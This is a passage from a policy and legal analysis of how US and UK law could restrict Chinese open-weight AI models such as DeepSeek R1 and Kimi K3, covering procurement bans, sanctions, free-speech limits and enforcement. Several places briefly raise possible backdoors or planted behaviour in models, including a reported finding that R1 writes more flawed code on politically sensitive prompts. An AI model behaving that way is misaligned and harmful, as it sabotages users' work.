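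Britain first blocked a deal under the National Security and Investment Act in July 2022, when it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company because the technology could have military uses. A minister could do the same if a British lab tried to license unpublished weights to a Chinese company. In the United States, CFIUS could not review such a licence because the Chinese company would not be buying or investing in a business, so the Commerce Department would have to use export controls.

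The Act might even cover free downloads, because K3's licence gives a British company a right to use the model, and the weights are at least valuable information. But the Act mainly addresses what a buyer might do with an asset, and here the buyer is British. It fits a British lab's public release better, because the release would give hostile users abroad the right to use the weights. As with export controls, the government would have to act before the release.

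The table compares the three systems. "Local" means American under the US rules and British under the UK Act.

| Deal | CFIUS | US outbound rules | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local company downloads a Chinese model | No | No | Arguable, but an unlikely target |
| Chinese investor takes 5% of a local lab and a board seat | Yes, if the lab has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data | No | Yes, if the investor gains material influence |
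| Local lab licenses unpublished weights to a Chinese company | No, unless the deal also gives control of a business | No, unless it is part of a covered joint venture | Yes |
| Local host pays a Chinese lab part of its revenue | No, unless the lab gains control or covered rights | No, unless it is a covered joint venture | Possibly, because the host gains a right to use the weights |
| Local fund buys shares in a private Chinese lab | No | Report or prohibited, depending on the models | Usually no |

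Investment screening can therefore deprive a developer of investors or force it to sell a foreign business, but the developer can still publish weights. Screening affects repositories and cloud hosts when a foreign investor buys a stake in them, not when they offer a foreign model. The American rules place no duty on people who only use a model. Makers of derivatives face the same ownership rules as original developers, and a Chinese company that sells a substantially modified model can lose American investment.

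## Barring a supplier from government systems and networks: the removal of Huawei

Investment screening does not cover a company that only uses a foreign product. But the government, as a customer, can refuse to buy the product and can refuse to deal with companies that use it. Congress required both for Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker of network equipment, and then paid rural telephone companies to remove their equipment. Lawmakers have since copied parts of this approach for AI models.

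### Section 889 and the FCC's list

Section 889 of the defence act that President Trump signed in August 2018 has two main prohibitions. Since August 2019, federal agencies may not buy systems in which Huawei or ZTE equipment is a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, they also may not sign contracts with a company that uses such equipment in its own systems, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the federal work. For example, a shipbuilder with Huawei switches in its head office would have to replace them or give up its navy contracts.

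Congress named the companies in the statute, so no agency had to prove a risk first. Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal court in Texas rejected the argument in February 2020, largely because the government may choose its own suppliers.

Section 889 exempts equipment that cannot route user traffic or read the data in it. A model on an agency's own server would not qualify if Congress applied that test literally, because the model processes everything the agency gives it. But the reason for the exemption still partly applies, since the developer receives none of that data.

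The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and radio networks, keeps a separate list of barred equipment under a 2020 law. The FCC adds a product when Congress or a national security agency has found it too risky. Carriers may not spend federal subsidies on listed equipment. Since November 2022, the FCC has also refused to approve new listed devices, and a radio device generally cannot be sold in the United States without that approval.

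The FCC extended its list to new foreign-made drones in December 2025. By then, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, police departments, farmers and power companies were using drones from the Chinese company DJI. They could keep flying those drones.

A weight file sends no radio signals, so Moonshot needs no FCC approval to publish one. The FCC can list software, as it did with Kaspersky, but listing a model would have little effect. The FCC could refuse subsidies for the model and perhaps refuse to approve a router with the model built in. SamSearch's *Senate Introduces Bill to Investigate Chinese Tech Companies' National Security Risks* describes a bill that could lead the FCC to list DeepSeek.

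### Why replacing Huawei took so long

The House intelligence committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and it worked. Chinese state banks also lent Huawei's foreign customers money to buy its equipment. A Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the terms of those loans.

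The FCC eventually ordered carriers that received federal subsidies to remove the equipment, and Congress set aside $1.9 billion in December 2020 to reimburse them. According to Chinmayi Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, Congress had to provide another $3 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years after the first appropriation.

The shortage of money explains much of the delay. The first appropriation covered less than two-fifths of the approved costs, so a carrier with $10 million in approved costs could count on less than $4 million. A small carrier that began work risked running out of money partway through replacing its network. Congress did not approve the additional $3 billion until December 2024.

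The work itself was also slow. A carrier cannot switch off the only phone service in a county while it changes suppliers, so it has to build the new network beside the old one and then move its customers over. Huawei's radios work with Huawei's central equipment, so a carrier often has to replace both. Tower crews were scarce, and in the mountains they can work for only part of the year.

Congress spent this money to remove a possible danger. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of a state using a Huawei backdoor for espionage. The case against Kaspersky likewise depended on what Russia could do.

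### From Huawei to DeepSeek

In August 2025 seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about DeepSeek's R1 and similar models (Senator Young's office, 2025). They recalled the programme to remove Huawei's hardware and asked Commerce to look for backdoors "to prevent a similar situation", but did not ask for a ban. They also asked whether DeepSeek was sending Americans' data to China or its military, how CAISI would help investigate, and whether Chinese developers had obtained restricted chips or broken American companies' terms of use.

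Their strongest evidence concerned DeepSeek's online service. The security firm Wiz had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. The database would not have held chats from a company that ran R1 on its own servers.

Four months later, in the defence act of December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to clear DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, Sharma writes. The Pentagon also bars its contractors from using DeepSeek, according to *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office.

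For civilian agencies, the government used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains that Congress passed this law after the 2017 order against Kaspersky. A council of agencies studies a supplier and recommends action. The Homeland Security secretary can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order in 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

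Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the DeepSeek order, dated July 24, 2026, and the government published it on October 20. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and immediately remove the ones they have. The order does not apply to national security systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists the department's reasons: DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the intelligence services wide access to private companies, the app collects personal data and has security flaws, and the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Only the last reason would apply to weights on an agency's own server.

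An agency may ask for an exception within 60 days if it has a compelling reason, such as a critical function that depends on DeepSeek. If the 60 days began on July 24, they ended on September 22, four weeks before the public could read the order.

The order applies to the company rather than to a particular version, which suits a product that changes quickly. DeepSeek had released its latest model a couple of days before the notice appeared (Chen, 2026, *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*), and the department did not need to begin a new case for it.

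DeepSeek would have difficulty overturning the order in court. In 2026 the Pentagon removed Anthropic from its supply chain after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on how customers use its Claude models. The federal appeals court in Washington read the 2018 act broadly and sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The case also shows that the government can use its purchasing power against an American developer.

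Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that agencies got six months to phase out Claude. The order to remove DeepSeek "immediately" was probably easier to obey because several agencies had already blocked DeepSeek.

### State bans and bills in Congress

States acted before the federal government did. By mid-February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia had all restricted DeepSeek on government devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order also prohibits anyone from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI over the state's wireless networks, so it applies to a visitor's own phone on a state office's Wi-Fi. Lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models, and Kansas enacted its bill in April 2025.

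Several bills in Congress would turn these separate measures into a general rule. The No Adversarial AI Act, which the leaders of the House China committee introduced in June 2025, would require the government to publish a list of AI models developed by foreign adversaries and update it every 180 days. Agencies could not buy or use listed models, except under limited exemptions for research and critical functions, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025).

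A list updated twice a year would keep up with Chinese developers better than section 889, which names its targets in the statute. It would still miss a new model for up to six months, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. The list would need to name developers as well as models, or it would always lag behind new releases.

The bill had not become law by October 2026, when its sponsor, John Moolenaar, described what it would do "if passed" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, which would prohibit certain AI models across the federal government, reached the Senate in July 2026 (AIP, *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, 2026). The China FIREWALL Act of 2026 (H.R. 10670) is a House bill. All three bills will lapse in January 2027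 unless Congress passes them first.

Whether such bills cover open weights depends on their wording. The Senate bill in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* covers the DeepSeek application or a successor application or service from its parent company, High Flyer, or a company High Flyer owns. An agency could arguably delete the app, run DeepSeek's R1 model on its own machines, and still comply. The No Adversarial AI Act avoids this gap by banning models.

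### What the government would have to remove

A carrier that wants to remove a Huawei radio knows where it is, but an agency may have a Chinese model in its systems without anyone there knowing.

| | Radio on a mast | Weight file on an agency's server | Model inside a contractor's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to find it | Check purchase records and visit the site | Search the disks; a renamed file is easy to miss, and an altered one no longer matches the original | Ask the contractor, who may have to ask its own suppliers |
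| What removal takes | A new radio, a crew and a network that keeps working meanwhile | Deleting the file and connecting the software to another model | Replacing the model and testing the whole product again |
| How it could return | The carrier would have to buy and install another | Anyone with enough storage could download it again | A supplier could bring it back in a later version |
| Who pays | The carrier, with federal help | The agency | The contractor, which may raise its price |

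Deleting model weights costs far less than removing Huawei equipment from a cell tower, but it is also easier to undo. Someone with a gigabit connection could download all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 again in about three and a half hours.

The DeepSeek order is hardest to apply to contractors' products. It includes "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This clearly covers a chatbot that an American company runs on R1, and probably covers Perplexity's retrained version of the model. It might also cover an ordinary program that contains no model but has some code written with DeepSeek. Under the purchasing rules that carry out such orders, contractors may not "use" a barred product in performing a contract. National Law Review said of the Acronis order that contractors could only guess what that meant.

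In his July 2026 letter, Cotton gave the example of large defence contractors that write Pentagon software with Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi. He added that Chinese models write more vulnerable code for American users. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 support the narrower claim that the model writes more flawed code when prompts mention subjects such as Tibet and Falun Gong.

A new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, shows how officials are handling products with several suppliers. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a temporary change to GSA's rules, and applies when an agency buys a product that relies on a language model and processes government data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the main contractor must pass the clause's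 requirements on to the subcontractors who develop or run the model with government data.

The clause relaxes the requirements about foreign origin and control for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training code and data as well as the weights. Contractors do not have to pass those requirements down for such models, but *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) points out that they do for open-weight models. The exception does not cover Kimi K3, because Moonshot has kept its training data private. The distinction makes some sense, because a reviewer who has the training data can look for signs that a developer planted something.

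Nvidia argued during the drafting that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not on who made the model. GSA partly agreed and limited the duties to subcontractors that handle government data. This deals well with the risk of leaks, but a model with a planted behaviour could still write bad code for a contractor that never gave it government data.

The clause also leaves out AI that a contractor uses only internally. Section 889 is much stricter, barring companies from federal contracts for having Huawei equipment in their own offices. Cotton wants a similar rule for AI, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models.

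Such a ban might change companies' behaviour more than any other purchasing rule. Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of technology to the government and also sells access to Kimi K3. If Congress copied section 889, Microsoft would probably have to choose between the two. The government would not need to show that a download is a transaction or that K3 is dangerous. Airbnb could keep its Qwen models unless it wanted federal contracts.

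To comply with section 889, contractors had to check for equipment from a handful of companies. An AI version would require a huge search, because contractors would have to trace the models inside their software, including any derived from Chinese models. Many could not do this without their suppliers' help, and a false assurance to the government can bring heavy penalties.

ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) carries a November Reuters report that administration officials were considering a rule to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions. The rule would also give the government a list of companies to contact if it later wanted a model removed. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support.

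The House Homeland Security Committee expects that removing established Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions, Smalley reports. The comparison with Huawei supports the worry about delay better than the cost estimate. Much of the $5 billion paid for new equipment and construction, while a company replacing a model mainly pays engineers to adapt and test its product. The committee itself estimates that replacing derivatives can take months. The total cost could still be large if thousands of companies had to replace models at once, but that would require a much broader ban than any now in force.

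### Sharma's argument about chips, cloud and training

Sharma thinks lawmakers have drawn the wrong lesson from Huawei. She agrees that the comparison fails for the weight file, which a user can copy, run on their own machines and keep forever, but she thinks it holds for the products and services that Chinese companies sell alongside the file. Huawei had power because its customers had to keep coming back to it. She argues that China is building the same kind of dependence with AI by giving away the models and charging for chips, cloud services and later releases.

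Her telecom example is Ethiopia, where ZTE offered $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit in 2006 to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded enormous contracts without competition, and had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

She finds the same companies active in AI. Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it, and it has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In August 2025, DeepSeek released a model in a data format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. When its next major model appeared in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on the first day.

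The House committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described Beijing's approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" to create lasting dependence. This is some evidence that Beijing intends to create dependence, but not that it is succeeding.

Chips are the weakest part of the argument at present. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will probably make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. With 1% or 2% of American output and many customers at home, Huawei cannot equip much of the world. Sharma acknowledges that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Malaysia withdrew its announcement within a day under American pressure.

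The argument also applies better to Egypt than to the United States. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and Microsoft's customers get K3 from an American host, so neither has to buy Chinese chips or cloud services. A rural carrier could not put a Nokia radio on a Huawei network without replacing other equipment, but a programmer can often switch from Kimi to GLM by changing a few lines of code and testing the result.

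Dependence on the next release is the problem most likely to matter to Americans. A business that has retrained Kimi for its own product may want Moonshot's next model, and Moonshot can change the licence or the price, as it already has for large hosts in the K3 licence. Beijing could also stop publication altogether, as it has considered doing, which would leave the business with an ageing copy.

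Sharma calls today's dependence on Chinese models shallow, because a ministry that can retrain an American model next quarter can still switch. Her argument is therefore mostly a forecast. As evidence of deeper dependence, she would look for specialised models, software tools and trained engineers accumulating around Chinese models faster than customers can switch. The many Qwen derivatives may be an early sign, but some developers in Southeast Asia build on both Chinese and American models to avoid being tied to either.

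If she is right, purchasing bans solve a small part of the problem. She accepts lists of barred suppliers for the government's own purchases, and inspection of both open and closed models. But a federal ban does not affect what Egypt or Malaysia buys. She recommends offering those countries open American models with affordable computing and financing. She thinks almost nobody is making that offer except Nvidia, which gains from any model that runs on its chips.

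A developer can thus lose its government customers under purchasing rules, and could lose many private ones under a rule like section 889, but it can keep publishing its weights. Repositories can offer the file to everyone else. Cloud hosts must keep a barred model out of the services they sell to the government, and under a broader contractor ban they might have to drop it entirely. Private users can run it unless they work on government systems or contracts that prohibit it. A company that sells the government a derivative model must know where the original came from and may have to rebuild its product on another one.

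## Sanctions, the exemption for information, and free speech

Unlike a purchasing ban, which affects companies that sell to the government, a sanctions listing would affect every American who deals with the developer. On July 22, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sharpened his earlier threat of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). Just Security reports that officials also floated an emergency declaration against Chinese models under IEEPA, the sanctions statute. However, IEEPA has an exemption for information, and the First Amendment limits every restriction on speech, including those Congress enacts.

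### What a sanctions listing does

IEEPA lets the President declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and block dealings in property that foreigners have an interest in. The President usually leaves the choice of targets to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). When OFAC puts a company on its main sanctions list, the company's American assets are frozen, and Americans may not pay it, supply it or accept its services. The same applies to any business in which listed parties own at least half. OFAC gives targets no warning, because they could move their money. It can also fine people who break the rules unknowingly.

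Full sanctions, unlike placement on the Entity List, would make it illegal for Microsoft to pay Moonshot a share of the revenue from Kimi K3. Foreign banks would probably drop Moonshot too, because they need access to dollars. Its planned Hong Kong stock listing would be at serious risk.

The Treasury has milder options. In December 2021 it barred Americans from buying shares in SenseTime, a Chinese facial-recognition company, just before SenseTime was due to list in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, left out American investors, and still raised about $740 million before the end of the month.

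Any sanctions listing needs a legal basis and some evidence. A 2015 executive order allows sanctions on foreigners who benefit from trade secrets stolen by hacking. It may not cover distillation, because the distiller collects answers that the American company sells to its customers, but a new emergency order could cover it explicitly. Courts usually defer to the government on national security, but in March 2021 a federal judge suspended a ban on investment in the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. The Pentagon had called Xiaomi a military company partly because its founder had won a state award and it was investing in 5G and AI. A judge could likewise suspend sanctions on Moonshot if they relied on unpublished suspicions about its training data.

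### How the exemption stopped the TikTok orders

Congress added the Berman amendment to IEEPA in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It denies the President authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". The exemption covers both commercial trade and gifts, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's examples include publications, films, compact disks and news wire feeds.

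In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, relying on the emergency he had declared for the ICTS rules. Commerce then prohibited five kinds of transactions with the company. The first prohibition would have removed TikTok from app stores on September 27, and the others would have cut off hosting and other technical services on November 12.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the first prohibition hours before it was due to take effect. The government had argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not TikTok's users. Judge Carl Nichols answered that the users' videos, photographs and news were informational materials. Because the prohibitions were meant to reduce the number of American users to zero, he reasoned, Commerce was indirectly regulating those materials. He added that Congress would have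 had no reason to mention commercial materials if the President could prohibit the business deals behind them.

Nichols distinguished an earlier case, *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which an appeals court let the Treasury restrict travel to Cuba by an American who imported Cuban posters. The travel was only loosely connected with importing the posters, while the TikTok prohibitions affected the exchange of information much more directly, because without the app there would be nothing to exchange.

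He also relied on a separate exemption for personal communications that transfer nothing of value, according to the law firm O'Melveny. That exemption probably would not cover downloading a model, because a weight file has value even when its maker gives it away.

On October 30, TikTok creators won a second case, *Marland v. Trump* (2020), in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Judge Wendy Beetlestone concluded that the government's reading ignored the word "indirectly", according to ASIL Insights (2021). In December, Judge Nichols of the US District Court for the District of Columbia extended that court's order to all five prohibitions. He also found that Commerce had probably failed to consider obvious alternatives to a ban.

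As Lawfare observed, Nichols took the government's concerns about Chinese law seriously and held only that IEEPA did not authorize this remedy. Beetlestone's ruling did not depend on doubts about the danger either. President Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021, so no appeals court decided whether the two judges were right.

### Are weights informational materials?

The statute's list of exempt materials includes films, which covers TikTok videos. The list doesn't mention model weights, but it is open-ended. The argument for including them is that Moonshot has published a finished work, in a fixed form, and gives copies to anyone who wants one. This supports Harrell's view, relayed by Interconnected, that simply downloading the weights may be exempt.

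It does not matter much that people need a machine to turn the weights file into something they can understand. The same is true of compact disks, which the statute names.

The comparison is also weaker because a disk plays the same recording every time, while a model produces text that depends on the prompt and can write code or operate other software. The government would describe K3 as a tool, even though it is distributed as a file.

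The Justice Department's rules on sending Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, which also rest on IEEPA, include a definition that supports this argument. *Information or informational materials*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits the exemption to "expressive material" and excludes data that is "technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". If a court applied that definition to weights, the government would probably win.

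But the definition applies only to the department's data rules, and its limit to expressive material does not appear in the statute. The Treasury's definition for its Iran sanctions, also in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the statute's open-ended list without that limit. Courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the department's definition may persuade a court but does not bind it.

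Both departments' rules also exclude from the exemption works that do not fully exist when the parties make their deal. The Justice Department gives the example of a company that agrees to build a dataset to a customer's specifications. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), an appeals court accepted a similar Treasury rule when it upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold planning software to Iranian companies. Courts no longer defer to agencies as that court deferred to the Treasury, but the distinction between finished and made-to-order works is sensible. The exclusion would not cover K3, which existed in full when Moonshot posted it, but it would cover a version that Moonshot agreed to adapt for Microsoft.

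An online service fits the exemption less well than a file does. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, according to Harvard Law Review. Moonshot creates each answer after the customer sends a prompt, so the government could call the transaction a service even if the model's weights counted as information.

A paid contract is a harder case because it would plainly be a transaction, but the exemption covers commercial transactions too. In *Kalantari v. NITV* (2003), an appeals court held that the Iran embargo did not stop an American from buying exclusive rights to existing Iranian films. If weights counted as informational materials, a host might be free to buy a licence to existing weights from Moonshot even if it were sanctioned. The table shows how much depends on whether weights count.

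| What an American company does after full sanctions on Moonshot | If weights are not informational materials | If weights are informational materials |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads K3 without a contract | Probably prohibited, if Moonshot has a property interest in the file | Allowed |
| Offers K3 files for others to download | Probably prohibited, at least for files in Moonshot's own account | Probably allowed, following the TikTok rulings |
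| Pays Moonshot for a licence to the existing K3 weights | Prohibited | Arguably allowed, following *Kalantari* |
| Pays Moonshot to adapt K3 or train a new model | Prohibited | Prohibited, because the work does not exist yet |
| Sends prompts to Moonshot's own service | Prohibited | Probably prohibited, as a service |

A licence contract would be easier to prohibit if it also gave Moonshot usage records or required Moonshot to provide technical support, because those are continuing services rather than the purchase of a finished work.

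### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

The Treasury has already tried to sanction published software that nobody could take back. In August 2022 it added Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, to its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The listing covered programs on the Ethereum blockchain, including some that their developers could no longer change or switch off.

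GitHub, the main website for sharing source code, removed the project's code and suspended developers' accounts. A month later OFAC explained that Americans could still copy the code, post it online, discuss it and teach it, as long as they did not carry out prohibited transactions with it. GitHub then restored the code. If Moonshot were listed, Hugging Face might similarly delete its models before asking OFAC for guidance.

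Users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) an appeals court ruled that the unchangeable programs were not "property" under IEEPA, because nobody could own them or exclude others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

A user with a copy of K3 could argue that Moonshot has no more control over that copy than anyone had over the Tornado Cash programs. The government would reply that Moonshot claims rights in K3 and sets conditions for its use, whereas the makers of the programs had given up all control. The user's argument would be stronger for a model under a permissive licence, such as DeepSeek's R1.

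### Which laws the exemption limits

The ICTS rules were issued under IEEPA, so its exemption for information limits them too. The 2020 TikTok orders relied on the same emergency declaration, and courts still blocked them.

Congress can restrict information despite the Berman amendment, because one statute can override another. PAFACA is not based on IEEPA, and a law that named Moonshot would not be either. The RESTRICT Act, a 2023 Senate bill that did not pass, would have given Commerce powers like those in the ICTS rules, but under a separate statute that lacked the exemption.

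The Export Control Reform Act is also separate from IEEPA, and the Berman amendment's exemption does not limit the Act's general powers. Commerce could amend section 734.7, the regulation that excludes published weights from the EAR, but only Congress can change the Berman amendment.

The Supreme Court also narrowed IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding six to three that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Books and artworks were already outside those tariffs because of the exemption for information, which Great Lakes Customs Law's *Trump Tariff Exemption* calls a "hard limit on presidential authority". The decision did not interpret the exemption or remove the President's power to prohibit imports, which the statute grants explicitly. It could still help someone challenging a broad ban on Chinese AI, because three of the six justices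 in the majority also said that measures of such economic importance need clear permission from Congress.

### Source code and the First Amendment

Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco suspended the 2020 order against WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, just before it took effect, because the order raised serious First Amendment questions. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no other practical way to talk to relatives in China. Beeler accepted that the government had general evidence of a Chinese threat, but found little to show that banning WeChat for everyone would address it. Officials had narrower options, such as keeping the app off government devices.

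Users of K3 have more choices, since a company that loses the model can switch to an American one and keep writing whatever it likes. A challenge to a ban on weights would therefore depend more on whether publishing or obtaining the weights is itself speech.

The closest cases concern encryption. Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when the government told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 an appeals court ruled in his favour, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing system let officials suppress it without a firm deadline or proper court review. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. Lawyers still often cite *Bernstein*, but it is not binding precedent.

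Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is a way of exchanging ideas about programming. The court added that code also makes a computer do something, and that the government may regulate this function more freely than the ideas.

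A third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), is better for the government. It concerned a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The court accepted that even object code, which few people can read, conveys some information, but it upheld an order against posting the program online because the order targeted what the program did. A government lawyer defending a ban on a model that can write working exploits would rely heavily on this case.

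### Is a weight file speech?

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that the encryption cases do not extend to weights. He writes that people use source code to express ideas to other people, while weights mainly instruct machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise predicts that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

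One reply is that the weights are made from human expression and exist to produce more of it. An article in Lawfare describes language models as models of "pure speech" and argues that the government should have to meet the strictest test before restricting them. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case partly on a right to information. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) applies the First Amendment to both publishing and using open models.

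Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a model's answers are not messages from one person to another. For example, ChatGPT may name a favourite Beatle that everyone at OpenAI would reject. The article still accepts that some laws about weights could be unconstitutional.

Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about what the numbers express, since no engineer chose any one of them to tell a reader something. But a ban that covered research, as one under the ICTS rules could, would still burden what researchers publish. CrowdStrike's research on R1, for example, depended on having the weights, and researchers also publish altered weights to support their findings.

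### The right to receive foreign publications

Moonshot cannot rely on the First Amendment for what it does in Beijing, because foreign organisations outside the United States have no rights under it, but Americans who want the model can make their own First Amendment claim.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down, without dissent, a law that made the Post Office hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, an American writer, had sued after the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court ruled for him because people should not have to identify themselves to officials to receive their mail. A law that made Americans register before downloading a Chinese model would be open to the same objection, at least if the model counted as a publication.

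*Lamont* did not end all controls on foreign publications. In 1968 an appeals court upheld Treasury rules that required a licence to import publications from China and North Vietnam, because their purpose was to keep dollars from those governments. Downloading K3 for free sends no dollars to Moonshot, so this reason would support a ban on paid licences much better than a ban on free downloads. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2020) thought the 2020 app cases could also affect Americans' access to traditional foreign media.

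### How strictly a court would review a ban

If weights are not speech, the government usually needs only a rational reason to restrict them. If they are speech, a court would first ask why the government chose the models it banned, because the reason affects how strictly the court reviews the ban. Strict scrutiny requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws survive it. Intermediate scrutiny, which the Supreme Court applied in *TikTok v. Garland*, is easier to meet.

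| What the ban depends on | Likely test if weights count as speech | The government's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: any model from a developer under a foreign adversary's control | Intermediate, if the aim has nothing to do with the model's views | The data argument that saved PAFACA fails for a model on the user's own machine |
| Capability: any model that can, for example, build working exploits | Intermediate, because the rule concerns function | The rule would have to cover American open-weight models with the same ability |
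| Content: any model that repeats Chinese government positions | Strict | The government would be choosing which views Americans may receive |

A rule based on a model's capabilities would be the easiest to defend, because officials could support it with test results and its purpose would be the same whoever made the model. To defend a rule based on origin, officials would need evidence that Chinese weights carry a danger that others do not, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 make that hard to show. A rule based on content would be hard to defend even if weights were not speech, because its purpose would be to suppress ideas.

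A court might doubt that a ban on Chinese models was about hacking if the officials behind it had mostly complained about the models' answers about Taiwan.

A licensing system raises a separate problem, because it stops publication before anyone has shown harm. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to stop a film, to go to court themselves and prove their case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This seems prudent, since deadlines and court review would do little harm if the courts later decided that weights are not speech, while a court could strike down a system without them in the first lawsuit.

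Sanctions would therefore hurt the developer most, through lost payments, services and investors, while its published weights stayed in circulation. An American repository could claim both the exemption for information and its own free-speech rights, though it might delete the files without testing either claim in court. Cloud hosts would have to end support and data-sharing arrangements with the developer. They could keep selling access to existing weights only if a court accepted that the weights are information or that the developer has no property interest in them. Users with old copies could make the same arguments, and OFAC would struggle to find those users. Anyone making a derivative model would be safest starting from permissively licensed weights and having no further dealings with the original developer.

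## Enforcing a restriction on copies and derivatives

Even if a ban on Kimi K3 survived every lawsuit, officials would have to find the copies and prove that each one was K3 or something made from it. Moonshot publishes its models openly, so its conduct needs no investigation, but it is hard to punish because it is in Beijing. The other four parties are easier to punish, though most of them are harder to catch.

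### Finding the copies

A repository can search its files by hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files practically never do. Hugging Face computes a hash for each large file it stores, so it could quickly find exact copies of K3's 96 files, whatever their names.

Changing a single weight gives a file a completely different hash. So does dividing the same weights among 95 files instead of 96, even though the model is unchanged. A repository would therefore have to rely largely on names and descriptions to find altered copies. Many people who upload a derivative name its parent on the model's page, which is why anyone can count the Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. Uploaders would have good reason to stop if naming the parent led to deletion.

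In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face. Programs that downloaded it from Runway's page stopped working, but users soon posted copies elsewhere on the site. The licence allowed this, and no law required Hugging Face to stop it. Under a ban, the site would have to keep searching for new copies after removing the first one.

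A cloud host is easier to police because it has to tell customers which models it sells. An agency can also demand the host's contracts, billing records and server logs. A dishonest host could sell K3 under another name, but an inspector could buy access like any other customer and test the model.

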